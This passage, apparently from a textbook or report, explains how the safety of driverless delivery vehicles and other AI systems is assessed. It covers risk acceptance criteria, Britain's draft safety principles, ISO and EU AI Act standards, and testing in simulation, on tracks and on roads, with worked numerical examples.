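Last, the analysts work out why each of these might happen. The operator might give permission because the picture is delayed, or because the screen shows only objects the software has recognised. In the second case the human check adds little, since the operator cannot see a pedestrian the software has missed. The maker could show the operator the raw video, make each permission expire after a second, and require the vehicle to check its own path before it moves.

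The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian fits this kind of analysis well, because its brakes and steering worked but it lacked information. The communication link matters too. Koopman and Widen mention a mass stranding of robotaxis blamed on a concert overloading the mobile network, although the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped.

The control structure should also include technicians. If a technician refits a camera one degree out of line, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead appears about 35 cm from their true position. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that the Institute of the Motor Industry criticised Britain's draft safety principles for setting no competence requirements for people who repair and recalibrate driverless vehicles.

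STPA does not give probabilities, so the maker needs another way to judge how much risk remains, such as whether the delayed permission will cause an accident once a year or once a century. STPA can also miss anything that the analysts left out of the control structure.

### Four acceptance criteria

Under the British principle of **as low as reasonably practicable**, a company must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than its benefit justifies. NCC Group describes how Britain's railways adopted safety cases on this basis in the 1990s. Suppose a second radar for all 100 vehicles in a fleet costs £200,000 over five years and prevents 40% of the 1.25 pedestrian collisions otherwise expected in that time. It then prevents half a collision, at a cost of £400,000 per collision avoided. If the authority values avoiding a collision at £300,000, the maker would probably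 still have to fit the radar, because the cost is higher than the benefit but not grossly so. The principle can require improvements even to a fleet that is already safer than human drivers. It must be combined with an upper limit on risk, because a risk can be too high even when nobody can afford to reduce it.

French railway engineers use the rule that a new system must be at least as good as the existing one, meaning that its total risk must not exceed that of a comparable system already in service. Because the rule compares total risk, the new system may add risk from a new hazard if it reduces other risks by at least as much.

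A **positive risk balance** means that driverless vehicles cause less harm than human drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends comparing the two under the same operating conditions, rather than using a national average, and counting injuries as well as deaths. Suppose human-driven vans hit one pedestrian per 40 million km nationally, with much of that distance on motorways, but one per 15 million km in the delivery district. A driverless fleet that hits one per 20 million km in the district would hit pedestrians twice as often as the national average, but less often than the vans it would replace.

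A careful and competent human driver is a stricter benchmark for a driverless vehicle than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. If those people drive 10% of the distance and cause 40% of the collisions, the remaining drivers cause 60% of the collisions over 90% of the distance, so their collision rate is a third below average. A driverless vehicle with a collision rate 20% below average would then have a positive risk balance but would fall short of the careful driver.

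### Britain's draft safety principles

The British government chose the careful and competent driver for its draft Statement of Safety Principles, published in June 2026. The consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), treats this as a minimum. Under the ten draft principles, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
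3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within its designed limits
10. take account of the territory where it operates

The draft contains no numerical target. The Department for Transport argues that early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, that local collision data are unreliable in some places, and that collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The delivery fleet, with one expected collision in four years, is an example of a fleet that is too small.

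The government intends to assess behaviour instead, and two of its agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. An examiner could assess the delivery vehicle before it has a collision, for example by checking whether it slows beside parked vans.

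The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This reasoning seems weaker for software than for people. Someone who passes a driving test can be expected to recognise a pedestrian wearing yellow, but a vehicle that passes may fail to. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a companion paper that summarises 80 responses to a 2025 call for evidence, records a related objection that automated vehicles may vary less than people do and so be consistently wrong in certain situations.

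Opinions differ on whether the standard is high enough. Participants in the department's public workshops gave it moderate support, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard. CIHT rejects the standard and wants driverless vehicles to show a significant reduction in deaths and serious injuries compared with careful and competent drivers. It also thinks the instruction to "be considerate" around vulnerable road users is too weak, and wants the vehicles to give them priority.

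CIHT also objects that the principles apply to vehicles one at a time, while cheap driverless travel could increase traffic. If injuries per kilometre fell by 20% and the distance driven rose by 30%, total injuries would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). CIHT therefore asks for an extra principle on induced traffic. An authority would find such a principle hard to apply to a single maker, because the extra traffic depends on every operator and on the price of a journey.

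Others find the standard too vague. In *Self-driving vehicles*, written about an earlier version of the policy, Cycling UK objects that the words "competent and careful" already appear in the legal definitions of careless and dangerous driving, where the charity considers them hugely problematic. The transport technology association ITS UK, in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), supports the draft as a foundation but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. A year earlier, ITS UK (2025) suggested that developers submit a quantitative risk profile benchmarked against human drivers.

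NCC Group opposes using human drivers as the main benchmark. It argues that engineers can specify, test and control how an automated system fails, and should be required to do so rather than to achieve a better average safety record than human drivers. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

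### Averages and the transfer of risk

Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people per 100 million km, 10 of them cyclists, and driverless vehicles would injure 60 over the same distance, 20 of them cyclists. Total injuries fall by 40%, so the driverless vehicles have a positive risk balance. But injuries to cyclists double, and their share of the total rises from a tenth to a third. All of the benefit goes to other people, whose injuries fall from 90 to 40.

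A learned system could plausibly fail in this way, because it may recognise some road users less reliably than others. MCIA's *Autonomous Vehicles*, a submission by the British motorcycle industry's association before the 2026 draft, stated that the technology still struggled to detect motorcycles and mopeds consistently. But Waymo's own figures, which the Department for Transport cites, show fewer injury crashes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so such a transfer of risk is not inevitable.

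Philip Koopman argues that a good average safety record is not enough for self-driving cars. He and Widen expect many people would find it unacceptable for pedestrian deaths to double, even if total road deaths fell by half. They also imagine a study showing that rolling through stop signs prevents rear-end collisions. A manufacturer could then improve its average by programming cars to break the law, but one of those cars might hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect at the junction.

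Koopman and Widen would define safety as meeting a set of constraints, one of which would be an acceptable total risk. Others could limit the risk to particular groups, require lawful driving, or oblige the maker to deal with a recurring pattern of harm. They point out that NHTSA already works partly this way, since it investigates specific defects and patterns of incidents and has not historically asked whether a vehicle is safer on balance. The patterns can be geographical. Of the 74 cases of robotaxi interference that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 occurred near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district and one of the busiest for emergency crews.

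The main reply is that extra conditions take time to meet, and people are injured in the meantime. The Department for Transport uses this argument against setting a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver, which it expects would delay both the vehicles and their safety benefits. If the city's vehicles would drive 100 million km a year and the maker needs two years to fix the problem with cyclists, holding the vehicles back for those two years would prevent injuries to 20 cyclists but allow injuries to 100 other people that the vehicles would have prevented.

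The reply is strong if the forecast of 60 injuries is right, but that cannot be confirmed before release. The reply also assumes that an injury avoided elsewhere cancels out an injury to a cyclist, which Koopman disputes. The draft British principles are closer to Koopman's view, since the sixth is that makers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". They do not define how large an increase is disproportionate, although a doubling would be difficult to defend.

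The maker may be able to release the vehicles on only some streets. Suppose a fifth of the driving is on the streets busiest with bicycles and accounts for eight of the ten extra injuries to cyclists, while the benefit to everyone else is spread evenly across all the driving. If the maker excludes those streets from the operating conditions until it has fixed the problem, the vehicles still prevent 40 injuries a year to other people and cause two extra injuries to cyclists. That is a net reduction of 38 injuries a year, compared with 40 for full release.

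## Choosing technical standards and judging what compliance shows

The maker of the delivery fleet now has a list of hazards and a limit on the risk it will accept. Committees of engineers have already published standards on how to analyse faults, test sensors and keep people away from robots, so the maker doesn't have to invent every method for meeting that limit. Most standards are voluntary and each covers only part of the problem, so the maker has to choose several, and an assessor has to judge what following them shows.

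### How a standard is written and gains force

Most of the standards in this field come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Their members are national bodies, and ISO's include Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI. These bodies nominate experts, who draft the text in a working group and try to reach consensus, meaning that nobody keeps up a serious objection. Each national body then has one vote. An ISO standard passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

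Employers usually pay for the experts' time and travel, so a small maker of delivery vans can influence the text only if it can spare an engineer, often for several years. ISO also publishes publicly available specifications (PAS), which need less agreement than full standards and appear sooner, and technical reports (TR), which give information without setting requirements.

A standard can gain force through a law that refers to it or through a contract. For example, a van maker may refuse to buy a brake controller from a supplier that has not followed ISO 26262. A standard can also serve as evidence in court. If a delivery vehicle injures a cyclist, the cyclist's lawyer can ask why the maker ignored a standard that its competitors follow.

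Complying with a standard helps the defence but doesn't decide the case. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) was a dispute over crushed rock supplied for a building in Dublin. The EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request to support an EU law, forms part of EU law. It also held that the legal presumption in favour of products meeting the standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the rock was good enough under the law of sale.

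### From the Commission's request to a presumption of conformity

The AI Act depends on harmonised standards, which pass through six steps.

1. **Request.** The Commission tells the European standards organisations which legal requirements to cover. It sent its first request for the AI Act in May 2023 and amended it in 2025. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.
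2. **Drafting.** Two of those organisations, CEN and CENELEC, gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers. They explain the law and point out problems, but do not draft or vote.
3. **Enquiry and vote.** The national bodies invite public comments on the draft. They then normally hold a formal vote on the final text.
4. **Review.** The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request. Its checklist includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
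5. **Citation.** If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clause covers which legal requirement.
6. **Presumption of conformity.** Authorities must now presume that a product meeting the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. As the European Commission explains, an authority that disagrees has to prove that the product does not conform.

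After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can still object that it does not fully satisfy the law, and the European Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. If a standard is too poor to cite, the Commission can write "common specifications" to replace it. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it had no plans to write any for the AI Act but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

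This route matters for two of the fleet company's three systems, the robot arm at the depot and the program that ranks job applicants. The vans need type approval, so following an ISO standard gives the approval authority evidence about them but creates no such presumption.

### Which standard answers which question

| Question | Standard | Published |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if a component fails? | IEC 61508, for any industry | 2010 (second edition) |
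| | ISO 26262, for road vehicles | 2018 (second edition) |
| What happens if nothing fails but the system performs badly? | ISO 21448, for road vehicles | 2022 |
| Can a learned component perform a safety function? | ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles | 2024 |
| | ISO/IEC TR 5469, for any industry | 2024 |
| Does the safety argument leave anything out? | UL 4600 | 2023 (third edition) |
| Are an industrial robot and its workplace safe? | ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | 2025 |
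| Does the organisation manage its AI systematically? | ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 |
| | EN 18286, for the AI Act | 2026 |

ISO 26262, like many industry standards, is based on IEC 61508 and takes the same approach to hardware failures and design mistakes. For software at level D, the strictest hazard rating, ISO 26262 highly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. This works well for a hand-written rule such as "brake if the object is a person and is less than 15 metres away". But the code of a neural network, the kind of learned model that most vision systems use, consists mainly of repeated multiplications and additions. A few images can run nearly all of that code without revealing which pedestrians the network misses.

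ISO/PAS 8800 addresses this gap for vehicles. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the learned component, specify what its training and test data must contain, and analyse how errors in the data or the model could cause harm. For the fleet's pedestrian detector, they might require a minimum number of images of wheelchair users at night. They must then use the evidence to argue that the component meets its safety requirements.

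ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. In the first, existing safety standards are sufficient. In the second, they are not, but developers can still identify the properties the technology needs and find methods to achieve them. In the third, developers cannot do this. A camera model that stops the robot arm when a person approaches would probably belong in the second class at best. The document is a technical report, which sets no requirements, so strictly speaking nobody can comply with it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set requirements.

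UL 4600 covers the whole argument for an autonomous vehicle's safety. It lists many topics that the argument must address but sets no limit on the number of collisions.

**Complying with ISO 21448.** For the late braking described earlier, the engineers first specify what the braking function should do and its limits, such as the cameras losing contrast when the sun is low. They identify the resulting hazards and set acceptance criteria. Next they analyse which weaknesses could cause late braking and which conditions would trigger it, such as a pedestrian in a pale coat walking in front of the sun. They record each design change, perhaps an added radar or a lower speed at sunset.

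The engineers also write a test strategy with a reason for each target, and report two sets of results, one for the dangerous situations they know about and one from a search for those they don't. They finish with an argument for release and a plan for monitoring the vehicles in use. An assessor can check that all these documents exist and agree with one another, but finding a condition the documents omit requires someone who knows the streets and the sensors.

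**Complying with ISO 10218.** An engineer who installs the robot arm has to assess the risks of the whole work area, including the gripper, the parcels and the people who clear jams. The engineer lists each safety function, shows that its control circuit is reliable enough, and tests the finished installation. Some of this is simple arithmetic. If a scanner stops the arm when someone walks in, the minimum distance between the edge of the scanned area and the danger is

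S = KT + C,

where K is walking speed, T is the time from detection to standstill, and C allows for an outstretched arm. With K = 1.6 m/s, T = 0.5 s and C = 1.2 m, the distance is 2.0 m. If worn brakes lengthen the stop to 0.8 s, it becomes about 2.5 m, and a person could reach the moving arm. The engineer therefore has to measure the stopping time instead of assuming it, and the instructions must tell the depot how to inspect and maintain the installation.

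The arm is easier to assess than the vans because anyone with a stopwatch and a tape measure can repeat the decisive checks. This advantage disappears if a learned camera model replaces the scanner, since the formula assumes that the sensor detects the person.

**Humanoid robots.** Cutting the power is a safe response for most industrial arms because brakes hold the joints in place, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO is therefore developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, whether on legs or wheels. It was still a working draft in 2025. Until it is finished, the maker of a humanoid robot for depot work has to justify much more of the design through its own risk assessment.

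### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act

The provider of the program that ranks job applicants must have a quality management system under Article 17 of the AI Act. The system must include written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after release, incident reporting and record-keeping, with staff responsible for each. EN 18286 gives requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining such a system in any sector. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation ANEC took part in the drafting from the start and expects stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

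The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, for Article 17 of the AI Act because its purpose and concept of risk differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, so a company can count a lost customer or a delayed product as a risk. The Act concerns harm to people, such as an applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess how their AI affects people, but a certificate for it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

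By October 2025, work on the Act's standards was far behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures the two organisations' technical boards adopted that month. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would see each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip the formal vote and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version. The boards wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

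Several members of the committee warned that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would undermine consensus and could have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), an analysis by the law firm CMS. They had reason to worry about the comments in particular. If a commenter finds a real defect but the draft is still approved, the defect can stay in the published text until the revision. If the Commission cites that text, companies that follow it would have a presumption of conformity in the meantime. The Commission's own review is the main remaining safeguard.

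EN 18286 was ahead of most other drafts, and its public enquiry was due to begin within weeks of the boards' decision. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, with effect from 14 October 2026. As a result, a provider that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to conform with the requirements the standard covers, chiefly those of Article 17.

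That presumption doesn't cover the program itself. The provider can't use EN 18286 to show that the rankings are accurate or the training data suitable, because other standards cover those requirements. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026), an online shop's listing, shows that the logging standard was still a draft in July 2026. Such delays helped persuade legislators to postpone the Act's duties.

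### What compliance leaves open

A company can follow a process standard and still sell a dangerous or unfair product. Suppose two providers of recruitment software both follow EN 18286, the quality management standard. Each sets a limit on how far its program's shortlisting rate for women may fall below the rate for equally qualified men, tests the program against that limit and files the result. One sets the limit at 2 percentage points and the other at 15. An auditor who checks only whether the providers followed their procedures would pass both, although far more women would lose interviews because of the second program. Checks under other parts of the AI Act might reveal the difference.

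Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. A quality management standard fits that criterion poorly because it is entirely about how the company is organised.

The best argument for process standards is that many safety targets are too demanding to test directly. Nobody can run a braking computer for the 100 million hours in the level D target, or more than 11,000 years. Careful design and independent checks prevent many of the mistakes that a shorter test would miss. An assessor can therefore treat compliance with ISO 26262 as good evidence that the maker looked for faults systematically, but still needs road data to know how often the vans brake late.

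The scope of a claim matters too. A supplier may advertise a braking computer as developed to level D, but that work relied on assumptions about the vehicle, such as that another component would detect a loss of power within 50 milliseconds. The van maker has to check that these assumptions hold in its design. If they don't, the van may fail to brake even though the supplier's claim is true. An assessor needs to know which edition and parts of a standard a company followed, what it left out and who checked.

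Standards also lag behind the technology. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest of its four safety levels, which gives little guidance to an engineer assessing a camera model in 2026. KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, notes in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* that the Commission counts delays in standard-setting among the ten worst barriers in the EU's single market. The first AI Act standard took about 41 months from request to citation, during which the delivery fleet, with new software every six weeks, would go through about 30 versions. Committees can keep standards current for longer by writing them in general terms, but as with the UN rules, that leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

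### Who writes the standards and who can read them

In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of JTC 21's members. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 of the 143 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, and civil society groups made up 9% of the total.

The Commission cites a later questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. The two figures may conflict less than they appear to, because the companies' share in the first count would fall to 38% if the 24 consultants counted as independent. But a consultant may be working for a large technology company, and outsiders cannot easily find out. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not who employs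 them.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It relied on *James Elliott* and on a 2024 judgment, *Public.Resource.Org*, in which the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law.

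The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the group that it was not responsible for the content of the standards. The Ombudsman asked how this fitted with the duty of "detailed monitoring" in *James Elliott*. The Commission accepted that duty but maintained that the technical content was a matter for the standards organisations, which are private bodies. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21. About a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

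The Commission argued against releasing draft standards and minutes. It said that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the 2024 judgment does not apply to these documents, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission may be right about the law, but the public cannot see which interests shaped the drafters' choices. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but the drafters have made most of the important choices by then.

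The Commission also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that build AI systems and know most about them. That is a good reason not to ban such companies, but it doesn't justify keeping their names secret, since a consultant can name a client and stay on the committee. Organisations other than companies lead some of the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. These two organisations, together with ANEC and an environmental coalition, share about €4.2 million a year from the EU for work on standards of all kinds.

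On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced that she had found no maladministration by the European Commission (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, but stressed that the procedures needed to be transparent.

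Transparency would not settle whether these committees should be making such decisions. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. For example, deciding how much worse a recruitment program may treat one group than another is partly a question about fundamental rights, which engineers have no special authority to answer. The Commission holds that its review, and the power of Parliament and member states to object, provide the necessary control.

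Even finished standards are often hard to obtain. iTeh Standards sells EN 18286 as a download (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026), although the standard now has legal effect. A company can treat the price as a business expense, but a rejected job applicant who wants to know what the provider should have done may have to pay too. At a March 2026 hearing of the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, a Commission official summarised the court's position as being that standards should be public, free and accessible (EESC, 2026). Sales help to fund the standards organisations, so free access would require another source of money. The Commission has since proposed a new regulation on European standardisation, which includes new rules on transparency, participation and access to standards, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026).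 Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

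## Testing in simulation, on tracks and on the road

After choosing its standards, the maker of the delivery fleet has to check whether the vehicles meet their requirements, such as slowing to 30 km/h beside parked vans, and look for dangerous behaviour that the requirements don't cover. It can run the driving software in a simulator, drive a vehicle on a closed track, or send vehicles onto public roads with a safety driver on board. Makers usually do all three because the cheapest and safest tests are also the least realistic.

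### What each kind of test can show

Bloomfield and colleagues compare four test environments, which differ in how much of the test is real.

| Environment | What is real | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully virtual simulation | The driving software | Quick, possibly cheap, and able to stage crashes safely | Sensor data may be unrealistic |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and the vehicle's hardware | Tests the hardware with little danger | The surroundings are still artificial |
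| Closed track | The vehicle, its sensors and the road surface | Real sensor data at low risk to the public | Hard to repeat exactly |
| Public road | Everything | Unexpected events | No control over conditions, and a risk to other people |

They tested a golf cart in two of these environments. Its speed control used a neural network to recognise people and vehicles, and a laser scanner and camera to measure distance. In the hardware test, the cart ran on rollers in a small room, facing a panel printed with the back of a car. The network often classified the panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. After a single mistaken braking signal, the cart had to stop completely before it could accelerate again. The laser scanner, which was meant to cover the camera's blind spot, also missed obstacles there. None of these problems had appeared in the fully virtual tests.

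The bed was partly a result of the test setup, since real streets don't contain cars printed on white panels. In the virtual tests, the simulator could process only about 57 seconds of driving in a minute, so it fell further behind as the test went on. Its timing also varied between runs, so the engineers could not repeat a test exactly. This makes regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests after an update to see whether anything has got worse, less reliable.

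Bloomfield and colleagues add that relying only on road trials is not generally considered ethical, at least without some prior assurance that the vehicle is safe. A safety driver reduces the danger, but once the driver takes over, nobody sees what the vehicle would have done. Engineers can estimate this by replaying the recording in a simulator. If safety drivers in the delivery district took over 400 times and six of the replays ended in collisions, the maker should treat those six as failures even though nobody was hurt.

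Road driving also gives engineers scenes to test in simulation and on the track. Suppose a safety driver reports that a van hesitated beside a man carrying a mattress. The engineers rebuild the scene in the simulator, run 5,000 variations and find that the van fails to brake when the mattress hides the man's legs. They then repeat 20 of those runs on the track with a dummy to check whether the fault is in the van or the simulator.

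### Scenario-based testing

Random driving is a slow way to find faults because nothing dangerous happens on most kilometres of an ordinary drive. Engineers therefore test scenarios, which are short descriptions of a scene and how it develops, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". They take scenarios from the hazard analysis, traffic law, crash records and recordings of everyday driving. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

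Records of human drivers' crashes mostly show which situations people find difficult. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity test centre, says that about 95% of driverless vehicles' accidents and disengagements (cases in which the automation hands over control or is switched off) happen in situations that are routine for people (quoted in Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). If this estimate is even roughly right, a list of scenarios compiled from human crashes will omit many of the situations in which driverless vehicles fail.

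To turn a scenario into tests, engineers choose which quantities to vary and a range for each. For the pedestrian, they might try five vehicle speeds, ten distances at which the person appears, five walking speeds, four kinds of light, three road surfaces and ten appearances. That makes 5 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 30,000 tests. At ten seconds each, they add up to 83 hours of simulated driving, but at ten minutes each on a track they would take 5,000 hours. Adding a second pedestrian, whose distance, walking speed and appearance also vary, raises the number of tests to 15 million.

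Engineers can't run every combination, so they concentrate on some of them. The delivery vehicle needs 14.4 metres to stop from 40 km/h on a dry road, so they can place many tests near that distance, where the outcome changes from a stop to a collision. This works well for braking, which changes smoothly with speed and distance. It works less well for a learned detector, which might recognise a pedestrian at 18 and 22 metres but miss the same person at 20 metres because of a poster behind them.

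Each test also needs an expected result. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) sets out how to evaluate scenarios by criteria such as frequency, criticality and complexity, and how to extend them into test cases with an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) helps engineers divide test cases among simulation, closed courses and public roads, but it covers motorways and similar roads, so the maker of the delivery fleet would have to adapt the method to city streets. A collision is not always a failed test, because nobody could stop for a pedestrian who steps out three metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h. The engineers may have to show whether a careful driver would also have hit the pedestrian or would already have slowed down.

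Scenario tests can also produce an estimate of how often the fleet will hit someone, as long as the maker knows how often each scenario occurs. Suppose a fleet has 100 delivery vehicles, and a pedestrian steps out in front of each one about once a month, or 1,200 times a year in total. The engineers simulate 120,000 such encounters, equal to 100 years of driving, with speeds, distances and weather in the same proportions as on the street. If 25 end in a collision, the estimate is one collision every four years. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the maker thinks, the true rate will be double the estimate. The estimate is also unreliable if the simulated detector performs better than the real one, and it leaves out every collision that begins in some other way.

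In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assessed specific skills and the overall crash rate of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on Mcity's track. It had six of the 14 skills they looked for and crashed 0.00301 times per mile, or about once every 530 km, which is roughly 1,000 times the average rate for human drivers. A crash rate this high takes very little testing to detect, and the result doesn't show how safe commercial robotaxis are, because they use different software. The tests also uncovered several previously unknown kinds of unsafe situation, which is a good reason to run them before release.

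A maker may say that its tests cover 99% of operating conditions, but an assessor has to ask what the percentage refers to. It could be the share of written requirements that have at least one test, the share of the 30,000 combinations that engineers actually ran, or the share of recorded encounters that match a scenario on the list. A maker could reach 99% on the first measure with only one test per requirement.

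For the last of these measures, an estimate devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good shows roughly what is missing. The chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is about the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. If the maker has recorded 10,000 encounters with pedestrians and 40 types occurred only once, about 0.4% of future encounters will be of a new type. A fleet with 50,000 encounters a year would have about 200 such encounters. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort the encounters. If they file the man behind the mattress under "adult walking", they won't count him as a new type, and their coverage will look better than it is.

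Some situations are left off the list because the tests examine one vehicle at a time. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many Waymo vehicles stopped and blocked major junctions. A single vehicle might have passed a test at a junction with no working lights, but that test would not have shown what happens when many vehicles have trouble at once.

### How a simulator earns trust

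The basic way to check a simulator is to run the same test in it and in the physical world and compare the results. Suppose the maker performs 50 emergency stops from 40 km/h on a track, and the vehicle takes 14.4 metres to stop on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. The simulator gives an average of 14.3 metres and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The averages are nearly the same, but the simulator leaves out most of the variation caused by tyres, load and road surface. If a pedestrian is 15 metres ahead, the simulated vehicle practically always stops in time, but the real one hits the pedestrian in about one stop out of six.

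The engineers must also compare simulated and real results on tests they did not use to adjust the simulator. If they changed the simulated tyre grip until the 50 stops matched, the match shows only that the adjustment worked, and they need a fresh set of stops to check the simulator.

Cameras and detectors are harder to simulate than brakes. Engineers can build a digital copy of a track, place the same dummy in both and compare the distance at which the software first recognises it. If that distance is 28 metres on the track and 40 metres in the simulator, perhaps because the simulated images are too clean, every simulated emergency stop starts too early. Even if the distances match closely for this dummy, they may not match for a pedestrian who looks very different, such as a child in a carnival costume.

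In October 2026 ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, which sets criteria and procedures for qualifying virtual test environments. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that it provides for qualification at three levels:

- **Performance of the simulation environment.** For the delivery fleet, an assessor could examine how closely the simulated stops match those on the track.
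- **Process of developing it.** The assessor could ask who checks changes to the simulator and whether someone can trace each result to the version that produced it.
- **Usage.** The assessor could check that the engineers use the simulator only for conditions in which they have validated it. Good agreement on dry and wet asphalt is no basis for a claim about ice.

An accurate simulator can still produce misleading evidence if an engineer uses an outdated version or applies it to the wrong conditions, so good performance alone is not enough.

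ISO described the draft of ISO/PAS 34506 as excluding the validation of individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics, and the evaluation of the driving system itself. The maker therefore still has to validate its camera model separately. Following the document can support an application under UN Regulation 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. The document may also need revision before long. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software that contributed to the document, hopes it will develop to cover the latest advances in simulation.

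The EU's guidance on its 2022 rules, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), treats the simulator in a similar way. It covers how to manage, describe, verify and validate the whole set of simulation tools. The guidance is voluntary, so a maker may use other methods.

### How far the vehicles would have to drive

If simulators leave doubts, the maker could try to prove the vehicles safe by driving them. The distance this takes depends on how rare the harm is. As with the fleet's year without a collision, the chance of no crash in n kilometres is e^(−rn), where r is the crash rate per kilometre. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

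e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A vehicle with a higher crash rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The table shows the formula applied to the delivery fleet, which drives 5 million km a year.

| Rate to exclude | Event-free distance needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| More than one injury crash per million km | 3 million km | About 7 months |
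| More than one pedestrian collision per 20 million km | 60 million km | 12 years |
| More than one death per 150 million km | 450 million km | 90 years |

The guidance on the EU rules gives an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which is even more demanding for this fleet. The fleet would have to operate for 30 million hours without a death, which would take 120 years at its average speed of 20 km/h.

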